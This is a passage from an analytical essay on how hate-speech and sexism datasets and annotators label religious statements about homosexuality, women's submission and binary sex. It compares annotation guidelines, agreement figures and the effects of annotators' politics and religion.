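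Derogation would have been a safer label for this comment, which says that Jesus once destroyed a country over homosexuality, presumably a garbled reference to Sodom. Approving of that massacre would be supporting violence, but the comment contains no clear sign of approval, and people who believe that God is about to destroy a country often warn others because they dread it. The hellfire example in the Arabic guideline has the same problem.

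Leviticus 20:13 (S6) is a clearer case if someone endorses it. The researchers list "Gays should be stoned" as an example of a threat, and a person who quotes the verse and calls for its penalty is demanding much the same thing. The researchers have no rule for the verse quoted on its own, but their annotators could see the comments before and after, which would have helped them judge such a comment.

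The simplest version of the dataset labels both threats and derogation "homophobic", so the Adam and Steve joke has the same label as a comment saying that people should beat homosexuals to death.

### The transphobia categories

Chakravarthi and colleagues separated transphobia from homophobia partly because of religion and law in India, where transgender people have a legal status and an association with Hindu gods that gay people lack. Their definition of transphobic derogation resembles the homophobic one and covers slurs, claims that trans people are inferior, and statements that, for example, a trans woman will never be fully a woman. They also labelled a comment derogatory because it described a female body with a male brain as a "genetic disorder".

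The definition of a transphobic threat is much wider than that of a homophobic threat. It covers anything that "discusses, advocates, incites, or plans" unfavourable treatment of transgender people, as well as preferences about how others should treat them. Read literally, it would count "Our church does not ordain transgender people" as a threat. The same sentence about gay people would not count, because the homophobic definition requires harm or violence. The annotators may not have read the transphobic definition literally, since every printed example of a transphobic threat calls for or excuses violence. None of the printed transphobic comments appeals to religious teaching.

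These categories are also very small in English, with 13 transphobic comments and 276 homophobic ones, 14 of them threats. About 94% of the English comments belong to neither group, so a classifier that never flags anything is right that often. Several of the models the researchers tested on the English comments did almost exactly that. For religious statements in English, the dataset is more useful as a record of what its makers considered homophobic than as training material.

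### "Being gay is a sin" in online debates

Holtermann, Lauscher and Ponzetto (2022), in *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation*, built the ABBA corpus from texts on debate.org, a site where members argued about controversial topics. Unlike YouTube comments, these texts usually give reasons, some of them theological.

To find candidates, they searched for sentences in which a word for a minority group appeared close to a word for a stereotype, such as "gay" and "sinful". The stereotype words for gay and transgender people included "sin", "immoral" and "irreligious", alongside "disease", "pedophile" and "serial killer". This search finds many religious arguments but misses others, such as a plain quotation of Leviticus 18:22, which contains no word for gay people. The list of stereotype words also omits "abomination" and "disordered".

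Four annotators then marked sentences, and the full arguments containing them, as biased or unbiased. Each annotator took a quarter of the material, with 50 arguments shared among all four, so most labels reflect one person's decision. They marked 358 of 862 sentences about gay and transgender people (42%) as biased, and 205 of the 601 full arguments. Because the search had selected sentences with hostile words in them, these figures don't estimate how much bias debate.org contained. The annotators marked the other 504 sentences as unbiased, even though each one put a word such as "gay" near a word such as "sin". Some of these were questions or rebuttals, such as a sentence calling the idea that homosexuals are more promiscuous "a horrible lie".

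In one sentence labelled biased, the writer argues that "being gay is a sin", that sins are poor choices, and that being gay is therefore a choice. Holtermann and colleagues use the sentence both as a sample from the corpus and as the first example in their guidelines.

The label relies on a dictionary definition of a stereotype, "a relatively fixed and oversimplified generalization" about a group. "Gay people are promiscuous" fits this well because it is a factual claim about a group and is false of many members. "Being gay is a sin" fits only loosely. It attributes sin to every gay person regardless of what they have done, but it is a moral judgment, which nobody can refute by counting. The claim that being gay is a choice fits better, so the example would have been more informative if it had contained only one of the two claims.

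The guidelines also label the sentence "Because being gay is a sin" on its own as biased, although it comes from an argument defending gay people. The writer asks what motivates people who bully and murder gay people, and gives this as the bullies' answer. The guidelines label the full argument as unbiased. Another rule treats restating an opponent's view as unbiased, and it could easily have covered this sentence too. Anyone who uses only the sentence labels will therefore count a defender of gay people as biased against them.

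Holtermann and colleagues then used the labels to test language models. They replaced the minority group in each biased sentence with the majority group and checked which version was more predictable to each model. "whats normal for gay people is immoral for us" was more predictable to GPT-2, an early language model, than the same sentence about straight people. Over the whole set of biased sentences about gay and transgender people, GPT-2 was the only one of the four models tested for which the stereotyped versions were significantly more predictable before further training.

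This test is hard to interpret for a religious statement. Many people have written that being gay is a sin, and hardly anyone has written that being straight is one. A model trained to reproduce what people write would therefore rate the first sentence as more likely, and the test would count it as biased. Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. A model that helps historians search sermons, for example, should reflect which sentence is more common.

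### Condemning acts and condemning people

The annotators agreed fairly well on the gay and transgender material, with agreement scores of 0.65 for sentences and 0.61 for full arguments. Holtermann and colleagues found that most disagreements concerned statements about a "homosexual lifestyle" rather than homosexual people. In their example, the writer argues that a gay man may not have sex with another man because they cannot conceive a child, and compares this to using contraception or having an abortion. The writer adds that a gay person does not sin by acknowledging his sexuality, but does sin by giving in to his urges.

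Some annotators treated being gay and living in a gay relationship as the same thing, while others clearly separated them, even though the guidelines nearly settle the question. The guidelines include a short argument that being gay is not a sin "at all" but that acting on those impulses is, and they label it biased. If the annotators saw this example, some of them either didn't think it applied or didn't accept it.

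Many Christians rely on this distinction between acts and persons, with good reason. People regularly condemn lying and drunkenness without hating liars or drunks, and parents often condemn what their children do because they love them. The debater's comparison with contraception also helps his case. His objection to sex that cannot produce a child restricts married straight couples too, so he didn't invent the rule for gay people. The catechism (S4) uses similar reasoning and pairs it with a demand for respect. Some gay Christians accept the teaching and live celibately. Anyone who labels S1 as hatred of gay people has to explain what the label means when one of these Christians makes the statement.

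The strongest objection is that the rule doesn't burden everyone equally. A straight couple who give up contraception can still marry and have sex, but a gay man who follows the rule can never have a sexual relationship with anyone he is likely to fall in love with. To him, condemning the acts means condemning every version of the life most other people take for granted.

Courts have taken this objection seriously. In *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010), a student group at a California law school argued that it excluded people for their conduct and their beliefs about that conduct, not for their sexual orientation. The US Supreme Court declined to separate conduct from orientation. In *Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott* (2013), a case about flyers attacking homosexuality, the Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that an attack on conduct can serve as a proxy for an attack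 on a group when the conduct is a crucial part of the group's identity.

The YouTube comments give some support to the Canadian reasoning, since people who talk about sexual acts can evidently still be hostile to gay people. Chakravarthi and colleagues report that homophobic commenters overwhelmingly targeted sex and ignored relationships, so much so that people defending gay couples had to ask them to consider the relationships as well.

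Defenders of the distinction can best reply that the stand-in argument would label too many views as hateful. Circumcision is central to Jewish identity for many Jews, but a person can believe it is wrong to circumcise infants without hating Jews. Some Protestants have called the Mass, the central act of Catholic worship, idolatry, and most people would call that a religious dispute. The Canadian court left room for this reply by upholding the finding of hate speech for only two of the four flyers and saying that merely publishing a passage from a holy text would amount to hate speech only in unusual circumstances.

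Critics can accept all of this and still answer that the statement affects the listener whatever distinction the speaker makes. A gay teenager who hears that any relationship he might want would be sinful is unlikely to be comforted by being told that he himself is not a sin. He may also have heard the same distinction from people who then treated him badly.

Which reply matters more depends on the label. Toxicity concerns how readers react, so distinguishing acts from persons helps only if readers notice the distinction and care about it. Most definitions of hate speech require an attack on people, so under them S1 and S2 should usually get different labels. S2 condemns even someone who has never had a relationship, so it can't be defended as condemning only acts. S1 can be read as condemning only acts, though the rest of a post can show that the speaker doesn't mean it that way.

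The label in the ABBA guidelines is the hardest to justify, because the annotators' task was to find stereotypes. The claim that acting on same-sex desire is sinful isn't a generalisation about what gay people are like, though it may be cruel or mistaken. Under the same guidelines, an argument against gay marriage isn't biased unless it uses stereotypes. By that standard, the short argument about acting on impulses should probably have been labelled unbiased too.

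### How later datasets changed the approach

Dacon, Shomer and colleagues (2022) cite the YouTube dataset as earlier work in *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals*. They used similar annotators but gave them a smaller role. They started with 9,930 Reddit comments from RedditBias, whose method Holtermann and colleagues had followed to build ABBA. Detoxify, a classifier trained on the Jigsaw competition data, then produced the labels. A comment was labeled toxic, or an identity attack, if it scored at least 0.5 for that label. About three-quarters of the comments were toxic by this standard, and 45% were identity attacks.

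Human annotators checked only a sample of 1,000 comments. The instructions limited the task to people who said they were LGBTQIA+, activists or allies. The 15 who took part reached an agreement score of 0.81, higher than in either of the earlier datasets. Their question was simpler and many of the comments were crude, so the higher score doesn't mean they had settled how to label religious doctrine.

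Dacon and colleagues print no religious comments, but one they do print, "Bisexuals are confused", is close in form to "Being gay is a sin". Detoxify gave that comment 0.98 for toxicity and 0.83 for identity attack, though it contains no slur or threat. Chakravarthi and colleagues list a similar claim, that trans people are "confused people who know no better", as derogation. Under both approaches, a short negative statement about a whole group evidently counts as abusive, however mild the wording. The same may not hold for "sin", which has a doctrinal meaning that "confused" lacks.

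Using a classifier to label comments also makes it harder to find out why a religious comment received its label. Chakravarthi and colleagues gave a reason for each of their examples, which a reader can dispute. Dacon and colleagues had no official definitions of Detoxify's labels and tried to infer their meanings from how the labels overlapped, so a reader who thinks a comment about sin has the wrong label has no written rule to challenge.

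*ToxiGen* (2022) contains more than 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, all written by a language model and balanced between toxic and harmless for each group. The toxic sentences are meant to be implicit, which makes them closer in style to S1 than to a string of slurs. In a check on part of the dataset, people took 90.5% of the machine-written sentences for human writing.

With this approach, researchers studying religious statements could generate hundreds of variations on "Homosexual acts are sinful" and see which words change the label. But much of the argument about acts and persons concerns what a speaker means, and no believer would have written the generated sentences, so annotators would have no speaker's meaning to work out.

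### A cardinal's remark and a score of -0.83

*A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) measured how the New York Times described LGBTQ people between 1986 and 2015. The study analysed nearly 94,000 paragraphs using word lists that earlier researchers had scored, rather than having annotators judge individual texts. It looked for four signs of dehumanization, which means treating people as less than human: negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust and comparison with vermin.

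One of their methods for detecting negative evaluation uses a list of about 900 verbs. The list scores each verb, from -0.87 to 0.8, for the attitude a writer implies towards its subject and towards its object. In "A attacked B", for example, the writer probably disapproves of A and sympathises with B. The program finds verbs whose subject or object mentions an LGBTQ group and looks up the matching score.

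One of the most negative examples that Mendelsohn and colleagues print, with a score of -0.83, is a remark by Cardinal Anthony Bevilacqua of Philadelphia, reported in 2002. He said that a "homosexual-oriented" person was not suitable for the priesthood, "even if he had never committed any homosexual act". The researchers consider the score correct because the cardinal judges gay candidates unworthy and the word "committed" makes homosexuality sound like a crime.

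The researchers' reading of the remark is reasonable, but the program based its score only on "he", "committed" and "any homosexual act". The score would have been the same if the cardinal had said he would gladly ordain a gay man who had never committed any homosexual act. The researchers acknowledge that the method handles negation poorly. In another example, it gave a positive score to a report that the Constitution does not protect private homosexual relations, because "protect" is a positive verb.

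This method would probably give "Homosexual acts are sinful" no score, because the sentence has no object. It would give "He committed a homosexual act" a very negative score, even if the sentence came from a neutral court report.

The cardinal's remark also bears on the dispute over acts and persons, because he explicitly set conduct aside and excluded men for their orientation alone. A defender could say that suitability for the priesthood is a special question, and that churches turn away many people they don't condemn. Even so, the remark is a very strong example for critics who doubt that religious leaders keep to the distinction.

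Another method averages the emotional positivity of all the words in a paragraph, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 2015 paragraph quoting Father McNeill, who said that homosexual love was good and could be holy, scored 0.804. That seems right, but a 2005 paragraph arguing that children ideally grow up with a married man and woman scored almost as high, at 0.765. Mendelsohn and colleagues call this a mistake caused by positive words such as "love" and "family". Paragraph 2358 of the catechism, which includes the words "respect, compassion, and sensitivity", could score too high for the same reason, so a program that counts words can be too lenient with courteous doctrine as well as too harsh.

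To measure moral disgust, Mendelsohn and colleagues took an existing dictionary of more than thirty words and word stems, including "sin", "pervert" and "disgust", and measured how closely the newspaper's use of "gay" or "homosexual" resembled its use of those words. The dictionary comes from a psychological theory that treats disgust as the opposite of purity and sanctity. But religious people also call pride, greed and lying sins, and those don't usually provoke disgust. An article about a church's debate over whether homosexuality is a sin could also strengthen the association, even if everyone it quoted said it was not. The researchers deliberately kept quotations because, they argued, a newspaper chooses whom to quote.

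They found that the newspaper's language about LGBTQ people became more humanizing over the three decades, but "homosexual" came to have much worse associations than "gay". By 2015, the words used most similarly to "homosexual" included "adultery", "fornication", "pedophilia" and "bestiality", while those used most similarly to "gay" included "marriage", "couples" and "equality".

The newspaper's style rules may explain part of this difference. By 2013, the New York Times had restricted "homosexual" to references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and to quotations and paraphrases. Once reporters stopped using the word for ordinary descriptions of gay people, a larger share of its remaining uses would concern sex or come from people who still preferred it, including clergy.

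Word choice can also affect readers. Mendelsohn and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which people asked about "homosexual rights" expressed less support than people asked about "gay and lesbian rights". The difference came mainly from respondents with authoritarian attitudes. The catechism paragraphs in S4 use "homosexual" throughout, as does S1. A church that wanted to keep its teaching about acts but avoid the worst associations could start by changing that word.

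## Labels given to statements on women's roles and on male and female

Gentler wording would have less effect on the label given to "Wives, submit to your husbands" (S5). General hate-speech guidelines mostly define hate speech as an attack, and S5 doesn't attack anyone. Researchers who build sexism datasets often consider the role a statement assigns to women, which can be very narrow even when the wording is polite.

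### A codebook made from attitude surveys

Psychologists have long measured sexist attitudes by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "Men are better leaders than women." In *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues collected such statements from 29 published surveys, the oldest from 1936. They kept 764 statements, 536 of them sexist. They derived a codebook (a list of categories with definitions) from seven of the surveys and had crowdworkers apply it to tweets.

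S5 fits the category "Behavioral Expectations" almost exactly. This category covers behaviours or qualities "that women (and men) are supposed to exhibit" to conform to traditional gender roles, and a wife's submission to her husband is a very traditional role. The other categories cover stereotypes and comparisons, endorsement of inequality, and denial of inequality or rejection of feminism.

The crowdworkers rated phrasing separately and would presumably have called S5 civil. But a tweet counted as sexist if either its content or its phrasing was sexist, so a civil rating would not have prevented a sexist label. The label for a bare quotation of Ephesians 5:22 is less certain, because a person who posts the verse may be preaching it or complaining about it. The crowdworkers could also answer that they couldn't tell without context, or that the text was not a direct statement of a sexist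 opinion.

One survey item, that keeping the "obey" clause in the marriage service is insulting to women, came close to S5. Samory and colleagues removed it, along with other items too specific to a Western cultural or religious setting. This dispute is therefore absent from their reference statements, but the codebook has no exception for religious norms.

They also asked crowdworkers to change sexist messages as little as possible until they were no longer sexist. For S5, one such edit would be "Spouses, submit to each other". The verse just before S5 in Ephesians tells Christians to submit to one another, and many Christians who reject male authority in marriage rely on that verse.

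Using survey items as examples of sexism has a weakness, because an item can help show where the person who agrees with it stands without being abusive itself. Agreeing that taxes are too high may be good evidence that someone is conservative, but the statement is still only an opinion about taxes. Some of the surveys, including a Traditional Family Ideology Scale from 1955, measured how traditional people were. To treat their items as examples of sexism, a researcher has to decide that traditional views of the family are sexist.

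In the study by Samory and colleagues, the crowdworkers' majority verdict matched the surveys on 743 of the 764 statements. The crowdworkers had first passed a test on the codebook, so the match partly shows that they had learned it. Most of the 21 exceptions were statements that were sexist towards men or that expressed benevolent sexism, which treats women kindly but as people in need of protection. The courteous tone of benevolent sexism evidently swayed the crowdworkers in some cases.

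### From abuse to restrictive norms

*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) presents EDOS, a dataset of 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, a social network that caters to the far right. It defines sexist content as "any abuse, implicit or explicit, that is directed towards women" because of their gender. This definition makes S5 less likely to be labelled sexist, since an annotator who applied the word "abuse" strictly could well decide that S5 doesn't qualify.

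EDOS divides sexism into threats, derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion, and divides these into 11 subtypes. None of the subtypes specifically covers prescribed roles. The closest is support for "systemic discrimination of women as a group", with an example that defends male leadership in boardrooms as efficient. A husband's leadership at home is a similar idea in a different setting. Another subtype covers patronising advice to women on subjects they know more about, and some wives would say that a sermon on S5 fits it.

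EDOS can also label a polite statement as sexist. Its examples of animosity include "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished", which it treats as a belittling compliment. The King James Bible has a fairly similar statement in 1 Peter 3:7, which tells husbands to honour the wife as "the weaker vessel".

The EXIST research competitions on detecting sexism initially defined it in terms of prejudice, which is broader than abuse. *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of the field, reports that the 2021 and 2022 editions used a dictionary definition of sexism as "prejudice, stereotyping, or discrimination" based on sex. The review describes the category "Stereotyping and dominance" as covering "assertions of traditional gender roles or male superiority". S5 clearly fits the first part of that description, assertions of traditional gender roles.

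*FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (2025), by a team that entered the 2025 edition, includes a prompt that describes the same category a little differently. There it covers "false ideas about women" that make them seem more or less suited to certain tasks, and any claim implying that men are superior. S5 is a command, so it isn't obviously an idea that could be false, and its label would depend on whether submission implies inferiority. Christians who defend the verse generally deny that submission implies this.

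*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) leaves much less doubt about how S5 would be labelled. Three annotators in each country labelled 3,200 YouTube comments from India, Kenya or Nigeria. They first decided whether a comment referred to gender, then whether it did so negatively, positively or neutrally. The guideline labels "He's the man of the house" negative, as "gender-role enforcement", and S5 enforces much the same role more openly.

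The guideline also required annotators to prioritise a statement's effect over its intention, so a preacher's concern for his congregation wouldn't change the label. If a comment contained both positive and negative material, the negative label took precedence. Ephesians continues with a command that husbands love their wives as Christ loved the church. Many preachers consider S5 misleading without it, but under this rule adding it wouldn't change the label.

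The annotators also labelled actual comments negative. In one, a Nigerian commenter praised a film, admitted to almost crying, added that a tough man doesn't cry, and gave the film ten out of ten. In another, a commenter told a young woman to repent and insisted that "a woman must respect her body". That comment also insulted her body, so its label can't be attributed to the religious language alone. The guideline's example "Women shouldn't speak in public", also labelled negative, is closer to scripture. In 1 Corinthians 14:34, Paul tells women to keep silent in church.

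Other schemes also cover more than open insults. *SWSR* (2021), a dataset of Chinese comments, counts a text as sexist if it expresses gender bias "in a sarcastic or tacit way". *Multi-label Categorization of Accounts of Sexism using a Neural Framework* (2019) has a "Religion-based sexism" category for discrimination or prejudice that stems from "religious scriptures or constructs", but it applies to accounts by people reporting sexism, such as a woman who writes that her pastor used S5 to silence her.

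This focus on norms is the main difference from the labelling of anti-gay speech. A speaker who replaces "Being gay is a sin" with "Homosexual acts are sinful" can argue that he no longer condemns people. S5 already condemns nobody. Under these schemes, the reason to label it is the norm itself, which every respectful version still contains.

Toxicity classifiers tend to miss this kind of sexism. Samory and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity scores were worse at detecting sexism in tweets than any other method they tried, including a rule that flagged every text containing a gendered word such as "mother". The scores helped detect aggressive phrasing but not sexist views expressed in a neutral or positive tone.

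Even systems trained on sexism data had trouble with subtle cases. Kirk and colleagues examined 162 comments that the ten best systems in their competition all got wrong. About 62% were sexist comments that the systems had labeled not sexist, and the largest group of these came from the animosity category. A classifier could easily label S5 harmless even if annotators labeled it sexist.

### "God created only male and female"

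Most schemes that focus on women have no obvious category for S7, which doesn't tell anyone how to behave. EDOS has a subtype for claims of "immutable, natural or otherwise essential differences" between men and women, with an example about differently wired brains. S7 comes fairly close to this, since many believers consider what God created to be permanent. But EDOS covers only abuse directed towards women, and the readers most likely to object to S7 are transgender or nonbinary.

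The instructions in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) include transgender women in the definition of women. The instructions cover "abuse or negative sentiment" towards women because of their gender, so "Trans women are fake" would probably qualify. S7 fits less clearly, because it doesn't mention transgender women and expresses no open hostility.

In *Beyond Binary Classification*, De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) included gender identity in their definition of sexism. They labelled 828 Spanish-language videos from TikTok, YouTube Shorts and BitChute, a video site with little moderation. One of their four categories of sexism, "discrimination", covers content that discriminates against people for their sexual orientation or gender identity, or that denigrates the LGBTQ+ community.

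The guideline gives three examples of discrimination:

- A speaker claims that more people are now gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender because they wanted to fit in and fell for "the lie of sexual identity".
- A speaker rejects the statement that sex is assigned at birth as unscientific, and accuses a doctor of using language that misleads children.
- A speaker promises to watch an LGBTQ+ commission that wants to introduce rules that "go against the family".

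The speaker who calls sexual identity a lie portrays gay and transgender people as dupes, which goes beyond rejecting a concept. The objection to "assigned at birth" criticizes a doctor's language without insulting transgender people, so it is closer to S7. If that objection counts as discrimination, S7 probably does too, since it uses "only" to deny much the same thing. The researchers' Spanish instructions to language models are broader and include criticism of people who choose a gender other than the one assigned at birth.

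The warning about the family raises a different problem, because a person could make it out of hostility to transgender people or because of a view about parental rights or legal procedure. Opposing a commission's rules is ordinary politics, and Catholic bishops have often used similar language about gender laws. The motive is also unclear in another of the researchers' examples of discrimination, a video whose speaker calls a transgender rights law an attack on democracy.

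These quotations, however, are fragments of videos that the annotators watched in full. De Grazia and colleagues report that BitChute creators often spread conspiracy theories about elites who plan to dismantle the traditional family. An annotator who had just heard such a theory would have good reason to interpret "against the family" less innocently.

None of the three examples gives a religious reason. The researchers searched for videos with hashtags such as #ideologíadegénero (gender ideology) and #leytrans (trans law), and none of their hashtags names God, a church or a religion. Their data may still contain religious arguments.

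In their guideline, Koch and colleagues label "Trans women are fake" negative and "Trans women deserve rights" positive. S7 falls between the two. Under their rules, an explicit mention of gender can be neutral only if it is purely descriptive. Many believers would call S7 purely descriptive, but an annotator considering its effect on a nonbinary reader might call it exclusionary.

Annotators for *MisgenderMender* (2024) decided only whether a text misgendered a particular person, which means referring to them as a gender they don't identify with. S7 isn't about any particular person, so it would be irrelevant. A Christian who calls a transgender woman "he" would be misgendering her whether or not his reason was religious.

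The other schemes don't separate these reasons either, including the earlier YouTube dataset, which counted the claim that a trans woman will never fully be a woman as derogation. Annotators would therefore choose from the same labels for "There are only two sexes" and "God created only male and female", but they might still label the two differently. Some may take the mention of God as a sign of sincerity, and others as a claim that transgender people offend him.

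### How far the annotators agreed

The research teams used different formulas, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. All the figures except the misgendering percentage are corrected for chance. The ranges for the Spanish videos cover two teams of annotators and two parts of the dataset.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Samory and colleagues | Sexist content | 0.62 |
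| Samory and colleagues | Sexist phrasing | 0.82 |
| Koch and colleagues | Negative, positive or neutral use of gender | India 0.83, Kenya 0.72, Nigeria 0.49 |
| De Grazia and colleagues | Sexist or not | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| De Grazia and colleagues | Stereotypes | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| De Grazia and colleagues | Discrimination | 0.49 to 0.73 |
| *MisgenderMender* | Misgendering of a named person | 87.4% of answers |

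Kirk and colleagues report no comparable score. Three annotators read each comment, and experts decided whether it was sexist whenever the three were not unanimous.

The crowdworkers who rated tweets agreed more about phrasing than about content. This makes S5 harder to label consistently, because its label depends entirely on its content. In 306 of the Nigerian comments, about 19% of those that mentioned gender, at least two annotators saw a reference to gender but no two agreed on how to classify it. One example is "man must hustle", which can be a remark about how hard life is for men or a rule about how men should live. Much religious teaching about men and women can also be read as either a description or a rule.

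Koch and colleagues accept that other well-informed panels could reasonably label contested cases differently. They also excluded comments without a majority label from their classifier tests, so a system could do well without being tested on the hardest statements.

### Should a gender norm count as abuse?

The designers justify their broad definitions mainly by pointing to harm. Kirk and colleagues argue that online sexism hurts the women it targets, makes online spaces unwelcoming and perpetuates injustice, and that subtle forms can also do substantial harm. Samory and colleagues cite research in which being the target of sexism had a measurable negative effect. This evidence concerns sexism in general and doesn't show how much harm a politely stated norm such as S5 does by itself.

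There is still a good argument that such norms can be harmful. A wife who believes that God requires her to submit may turn down a job, or stay with a husband who hits her. She is more likely to accept this belief from a kind pastor than from a stranger who insults her, so if the norm is harmful, stating it respectfully may increase the harm.

The main objection is that these schemes label a contested moral view as abuse. Many women believe S5 and teach it to other women. They often say that husbands and wives have equal worth but different roles, as an officer and a soldier do. Critics reply that a soldier can be promoted, but a wife can't become a husband. That is a strong argument against the doctrine, but it doesn't show that stating the doctrine is abusive.

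The objection applies most directly to EDOS, because its definition makes sexism a kind of abuse. Kirk and colleagues concede that the limits of sexism are "culturally contested" and that people may legitimately disagree about them. They hired only women as annotators, partly to reduce bias and partly to involve the people sexism harms most. *ALTO* (2026), a dataset on online gender-based violence in Africa and the Levant, followed the same approach but acknowledges that annotators of a single gender don't capture every perspective.

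Women also disagree among themselves about S5. All 19 EDOS annotators were based in the UK. Twelve answered a survey about their backgrounds, and 11 of those were 30 or younger. The published answers cover age, education, nationality, ethnicity and sexual orientation, but not religion, so readers cannot tell whether the group included women who accept the teaching.

Training made a large difference to the EDOS labels. In a pilot with 200 comments, Kirk and colleagues compared annotators' majority votes with labels the team had already set. Untrained crowdworkers called almost everything sexist, correctly labelling 96% of the sexist comments but only 4% of the non-sexist ones. The trained women's votes matched 96% of the labels overall. Training prevents many false alarms, but on a statement such as S5 it would also teach annotators the designers' answer to a moral question.

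Keeping the separate ratings would address much of the objection. Samory and colleagues' codebook lets an annotator record S5 as a traditional expectation expressed in civil language. A researcher studying how common such expectations are could count it, and a moderator looking for harassment could ignore it. The final yes-or-no label discards that information and puts S5 in the same class as "Burn all women!", one of the codebook's examples of sexist phrasing.

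## How annotators' religion and politics change the label

Kirk and colleagues did not ask their annotators about religion in their survey, and many dataset makers don't even publish where their annotators live. These are serious gaps for a statement such as S5, because annotators' religion and politics both affect how they label a text, even under the same instructions. Studies of religious annotators cover online abuse in general, while the best evidence on statements about gay people concerns annotators' politics.

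### Opinions on "homosexuality is a sin"

For its *2017 Free Speech and Tolerance Survey*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worked with the polling company YouGov to survey 2,300 Americans. It reports that 90% of liberals and 47% of conservatives considered it hateful or offensive to say that homosexuality is a sin, a statement very close to "Being gay is a sin" (S2).

The split was almost the same, at 87% and 47%, for the statement that women shouldn't fight in military combat roles. Like "Wives, submit to your husbands" (S5), that statement limits women's roles without insulting them.

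These figures measure what people think of saying that homosexuality is a sin, not whether they believe it. A conservative could believe it and still think it unkind to say, which may be why nearly half of conservatives agreed. The figures also combine "hateful" with "offensive", so they don't show how many people would call the statement hate speech. The figures were much lower when a narrower question asked whether it is hate speech to say that transgender people have a mental disorder. 59% of liberals and 17% of conservatives said it is.

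If an annotation panel consisted only of liberals and conservatives who answered as these respondents did, only 7% of its members would have to be liberals for half the panel to call "homosexuality is a sin" hateful or offensive. About 79% would have to be liberals for half the panel to call the statement about transgender people hate speech. The panel's politics would therefore hardly affect the majority label on the statement about sin, but would usually determine the label on the statement about transgender people.

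### Comments on LGBTQ+ news

Political differences also appear when people label real comments. For *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Pofcher, Homan and colleagues collected about 1.4 million comments posted under YouTube videos on LGBTQ+ topics from Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. They selected 3,750 and gave each one to a Republican, a Democrat and an independent, who labelled it positive, negative or neutral towards the LGBTQ+ community, or irrelevant to it. All 375 raters lived in the US, and 98 identified as LGBTQ+.

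Agreement among the three raters was 0.431. They gave three different labels to 11.3% of the comments, and the researchers left these comments out when they trained a model on majority votes. The researchers had chosen 900 of the comments because an earlier model was unsure how to classify them, so three-way splits are probably rarer among ordinary comments.

The table shows agreement between pairs of groups. The last column covers language models that the researchers trained on each group's labels and then ran on 150,000 new comments.

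| Pair | Agreement between people | Agreement between models trained on their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.396 | 0.573 |

Republicans' labels differed from those of the other groups, and models trained on the labels showed the same difference. Agreement between LGBTQ+ raters and other raters was 0.449. Pofcher and colleagues conclude that politics affected the labels more than LGBTQ+ identity did.

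The size of the political effect is hard to judge because only one Republican read each comment, so nobody knows how often two Republicans would have agreed. If Republicans often disagree with each other, some of the gap comes from that disagreement and not from a shared Republican standard.

Some disagreements may also come from different readings of a comment. In one example, a commenter thanks somebody for a story that "highlights how messed up the treatment is for Trans people". The Republican rater labelled it negative and the other two raters labelled it positive. The researchers present this as a sign of Republican raters' hostility to transgender people. But "treatment" can also mean medical treatment, and a rater who read it that way might well see the comment as an attack on gender medicine.

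Raters can also disagree because they understand "negative" differently. One rater wrote in feedback that "Comments speaking truth about the alphabet mafia are not negative", using a mocking name for LGBTQ+ people. The researchers rightly class this feedback as homophobic, but it also shows that the rater took "negative" to mean something like "unfair", while the researchers meant "hostile". A gentler believer could likewise label "Homosexual acts are sinful" (S1) neutral because he thinks it is true.

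The annotation guidelines list "Marriage should only be between a man and a woman", a statement many churches teach, under "non-hope speech" as an example of a call for policies that harm LGBTQ+ people. This category covers every comment that doesn't support LGBTQ+ people, including neutral and irrelevant ones, so it isn't a hate category despite the paper's title. Its examples also include "Abortion is a sin!", which isn't about LGBTQ+ people. Raters choosing among the four labels would probably have called the marriage statement negative, but the researchers don't report a label for it.

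Pofcher and colleagues also tested language models zero-shot, meaning without training them on any of the labels. GPT-4o mini matched 59.6% of the Democrats' labels, 58.6% of the independents' and 55.2% of the Republicans'. Two smaller open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, had similar gaps. The researchers conclude that such models align more with liberal raters. That is true, but the models agreed almost as much with the independents, and a group whose members disagree among themselves is harder for any model to match. All three models date from 2024, so the gap may be different for current ones.

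The researchers don't report their raters' religion. Many Republicans are not religious and many Democrats are, so the party results don't show how believers and non-believers differ in their ratings.

### Religious annotators and online abuse

Religious annotators appear to be stricter than others about online abuse in general. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (the study of personal tuning mentioned earlier), Kumar and colleagues recruited 17,280 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person rated 20 comments from a collection of 107,620. The researchers had taken the comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, using Perspective scores to include many that people were likely to disagree about.

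Of the participants, 31% said religion was very important to them, 32% said it was not important, and 16% identified as LGBTQ+. The researchers counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as toxic, then estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. In the table, a value above 1 means people with the trait were more likely to apply the label than the comparison group. The last column covers only comments that the participant considered at least slightly toxic.

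| Trait | Comparison group | Odds of rating a comment toxic | Odds of calling a toxic comment an identity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.840 | 1.305 |
| Religion somewhat important | Religion not important | 1.572 | 1.291 |
| Religion not too important | Religion not important | 1.216 | 1.163 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.644 | 1.270 |
| Has been a target of toxic comments | Has not | 1.482 | 1.156 |
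| Parent | Not a parent | 1.330 | 1.106 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.024 (not significant) | 0.994 (not significant) |

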